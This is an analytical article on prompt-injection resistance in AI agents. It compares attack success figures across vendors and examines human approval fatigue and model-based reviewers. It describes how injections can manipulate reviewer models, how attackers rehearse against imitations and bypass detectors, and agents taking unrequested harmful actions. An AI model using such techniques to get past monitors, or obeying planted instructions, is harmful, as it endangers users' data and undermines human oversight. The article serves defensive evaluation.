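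### How well current models resist

The major developers now publish injection results, but their tests differ too much for a direct ranking.

Anthropic's attack success figures for Claude Opus 5 are the lowest. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against the company's browser agents in 129 scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later release, reports further improvement against indirect injection. Anthropic has since released newer models, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

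OpenAI tests direct and indirect attacks separately. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the August 2026 results. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of the direct attacks that GPT-Red wrote, but on 3.77 percent of the indirect attacks, which were in material that a tool returned. Cross reported a slightly better score on indirect attacks for the newer GPT-6 Sol.

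Published figures for Gemini are older. Wizwand's results table *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026) lists a 29.6 percent attack success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro in May. A brief search found no comparable figure for Gemini 4.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
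| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 2.87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks, average | 3.77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | LivePI, May 2026 | 29.6% |

LivePI is more useful for comparing companies because it gave models from all three the same test. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 10.7 percent of the time and GPT-5.3-Codex 27.2 percent, so Gemini 3.1 Pro was close to OpenAI's model and well behind Anthropic's. Gray Swan ran another shared test with the UK's AI Security Institute, giving attackers 100 attempts in each of 19 scenarios. Attackers succeeded up to 75.6 percent of the time against Gemini models and 4.8 percent against Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*. All these models now have successors, so the gap may have changed.

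Even within one company, results vary with the test. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest failure rate of the three GPT-5.6 models in OpenAI's indirect prompt injection tests, at 2.94 percent. But when Nakibly and Babo replayed real GitHub attacks against five models, it was the only one that followed any of them.

### People as reviewers

Many agents ask the user to approve risky actions, but this achieves little when the agent asks all the time. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, but users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, so they evidently can say no when a question seems to deserve thought. A quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips all permission checks.

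Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task and did not know which behavior the company was measuring. Partway through, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

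Anthropic then ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each tool call and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that the tester had approved and allowed only 6 that the tester had rejected.

The testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own files. They might have been more attentive at work, though probably not much more, given the 97 percent approval rate. The test is also weak evidence about injection in particular, since an attacker would try to make the command look routine, which could lower both scores.

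Meta's Agents Rule of Two allows an agent to have all three risky properties if a person supervises it. These results suggest that supervision provides little protection if it means clicking through dozens of approval prompts an hour. Companies would get more from human reviewers by asking them about fewer, larger decisions, as Stripe does with sensitive actions.

### Models as reviewers

A model doesn't tire, and auto mode's blocking rate stayed the same however long the session ran. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the controlled test because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm.

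Attackers can also target the reviewer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12 percent of them. Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell to 7 percent. The improvement is more convincing because part of the second test used attacks that Anthropic had never received.

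An injection can also manipulate a reviewer that reads untrusted text, for instance by telling it to treat a page as safe. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model for web agents to resist such injections, using an attacker that learned from its own failures. They also tested general models as reviewers on a mix of malicious and harmless pages.

| Reviewer | Malicious pages caught | Harmless pages wrongly flagged |
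|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.1% | About 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.2% | About 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.4% | About 17% |

The last column follows from the accuracy figures that Cao and colleagues published, since half of the test pages were harmless. The harmless pages contained added messages that resembled injections, so reviewers would raise fewer false alarms on ordinary websites. Still, the reviewer that caught the most attacks also interrupted the most legitimate work.

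A series of checks can be much stronger than a single check. If a model follows 1 percent of injections and a reviewer misses 7 percent of the resulting actions, only 0.07 percent of injections get through, provided the failures are independent. They may not be, because a plausible excuse in the planted text can get past both. Nasr and colleagues bypassed the model and its detector together, even when they combined several detectors.

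### What zero out of 720 means

Anthropic hired an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack Claude Code. The firm wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times. A successful attack would have caused serious harm outside the test, such as stolen data or a fraudulent payment. The firm ran the same scenarios against OpenAI's Codex.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
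| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models without permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with full access | 19.03% |

The second row shows that Claude's models resisted almost every attack without auto mode. That left the reviewer with hardly anything to stop, so we can't learn much from the test about how good it is. OpenAI's reviewer faced many more attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and it stopped about seven in ten of them. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

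Zero successes do not mean a zero success rate. A standard way to find the highest plausible rate is to ask which value of *p* would produce an unbroken run of failures only 5 percent of the time:

*(1 − p)⁷²⁰ = 0.05*

If the 720 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate is about 0.4 percent per attempt. But the ten runs of each scenario use the same trick on the same task, so their results are probably linked. If the repeat runs add no new information, the evidence is only 72 failed attacks, and the same calculation gives a limit of about 4 percent. The correct limit is probably between these two, and the real rate could be far below it.

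Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs had refined those attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and did not adapt them to the newer models or to auto mode. Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in earlier evaluations. Nicholas Carlini, a main contributor to that study, also contributed to Anthropic's article. The test also used a browser connection without either company's browser safeguards, so a finished product might do better.

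### Willison's reply

Willison agreed that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step. He thought it plainly helps with accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. For example, it stopped one of Anthropic's own agents from publishing an internal report on a public site after an upload failed. Willison worries more about injection by an attacker. He pointed to the 11 percent of dangerous commands that auto mode let through, and wrote that leading models had proved very good at finding ways through firewalls when they trust the source of their instructions. He therefore wanted to work harder on running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

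He had also predicted that insecure coding agents would cause a disaster in 2026 on the scale of the Challenger accident, and wrote that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong". By early December, no such disaster had become public.

Rehberger's attack on auto mode, with its claimed 80 percent success rate, came less than three weeks after Anthropic's article. Willison (2026) recounts that in a few runs Claude noticed the hostile program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. He endorsed Rehberger's advice to run unattended agents in a sandbox with limited network access and to keep passwords and keys out of their reach.

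Three days later, Willison accepted a reader's correction that this was not a classic prompt injection. Claude ran an ordinary program in a folder where the attacker had left a harmful file, and never obeyed a malicious instruction from the website. The attack therefore doesn't contradict the result from Trajectory Labs, but it could still take over a programmer's machine. Limiting what the agent can reach would reduce the damage from either kind of attack.

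Anthropic says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

### Which agents could keep all three conditions

Whether a better model or a reviewer can replace these restrictions depends on how many hostile texts an agent will encounter and how much harm one successful injection would do. A programmer's agent that works mostly on internal code might encounter 20 serious injections in a year. At the more favorable upper limit of 0.4 percent per attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most 8 percent. An assistant that reads a company's public inbox might encounter 1,000, so the chance could be as high as 98 percent.

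Monitoring helps less than it seems to, because an attacker can buy the same product and practice on an imitation of the target. The target company then sees only the attack that worked. The vendor may notice the practice attacks on its own servers, but not if the agent runs on an open model that the attacker can download. Attackers can also target many agents at once. If 10,000 agents read the same poisoned page and 0.4 percent obey it, the attacker has 40 victims.

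The published numbers reasonably support leaving all three conditions in place for a coding agent that uses one of the most resistant models, works on code of modest value and has only test credentials. If an attack succeeds, the owner replaces some keys and restores some files. Auto mode is a clear improvement for anyone who now approves every request or has turned the prompts off. The case for leaving all three conditions in place is weaker with a less resistant model. At the 5.83 percent attack success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol in the Trajectory Labs test, an attacker making 20 independent attempts would have about a 70 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

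The failure rates are too high to justify leaving the conditions for an attack in place for an agent that handles medical records, searches an executive's mailbox or pays invoices from strangers. Attackers have good reason to work hard on such targets, and the harm may be irreversible. The rates are also too high for a bot like Cline's, where anyone with a GitHub account could submit text and a successful attacker could publish software to thousands of computers. Cline's maintainers could easily have kept the bot away from the shared cache. Even with a 0.1 percent failure rate, they would have been relying on nobody trying a few hundred times.
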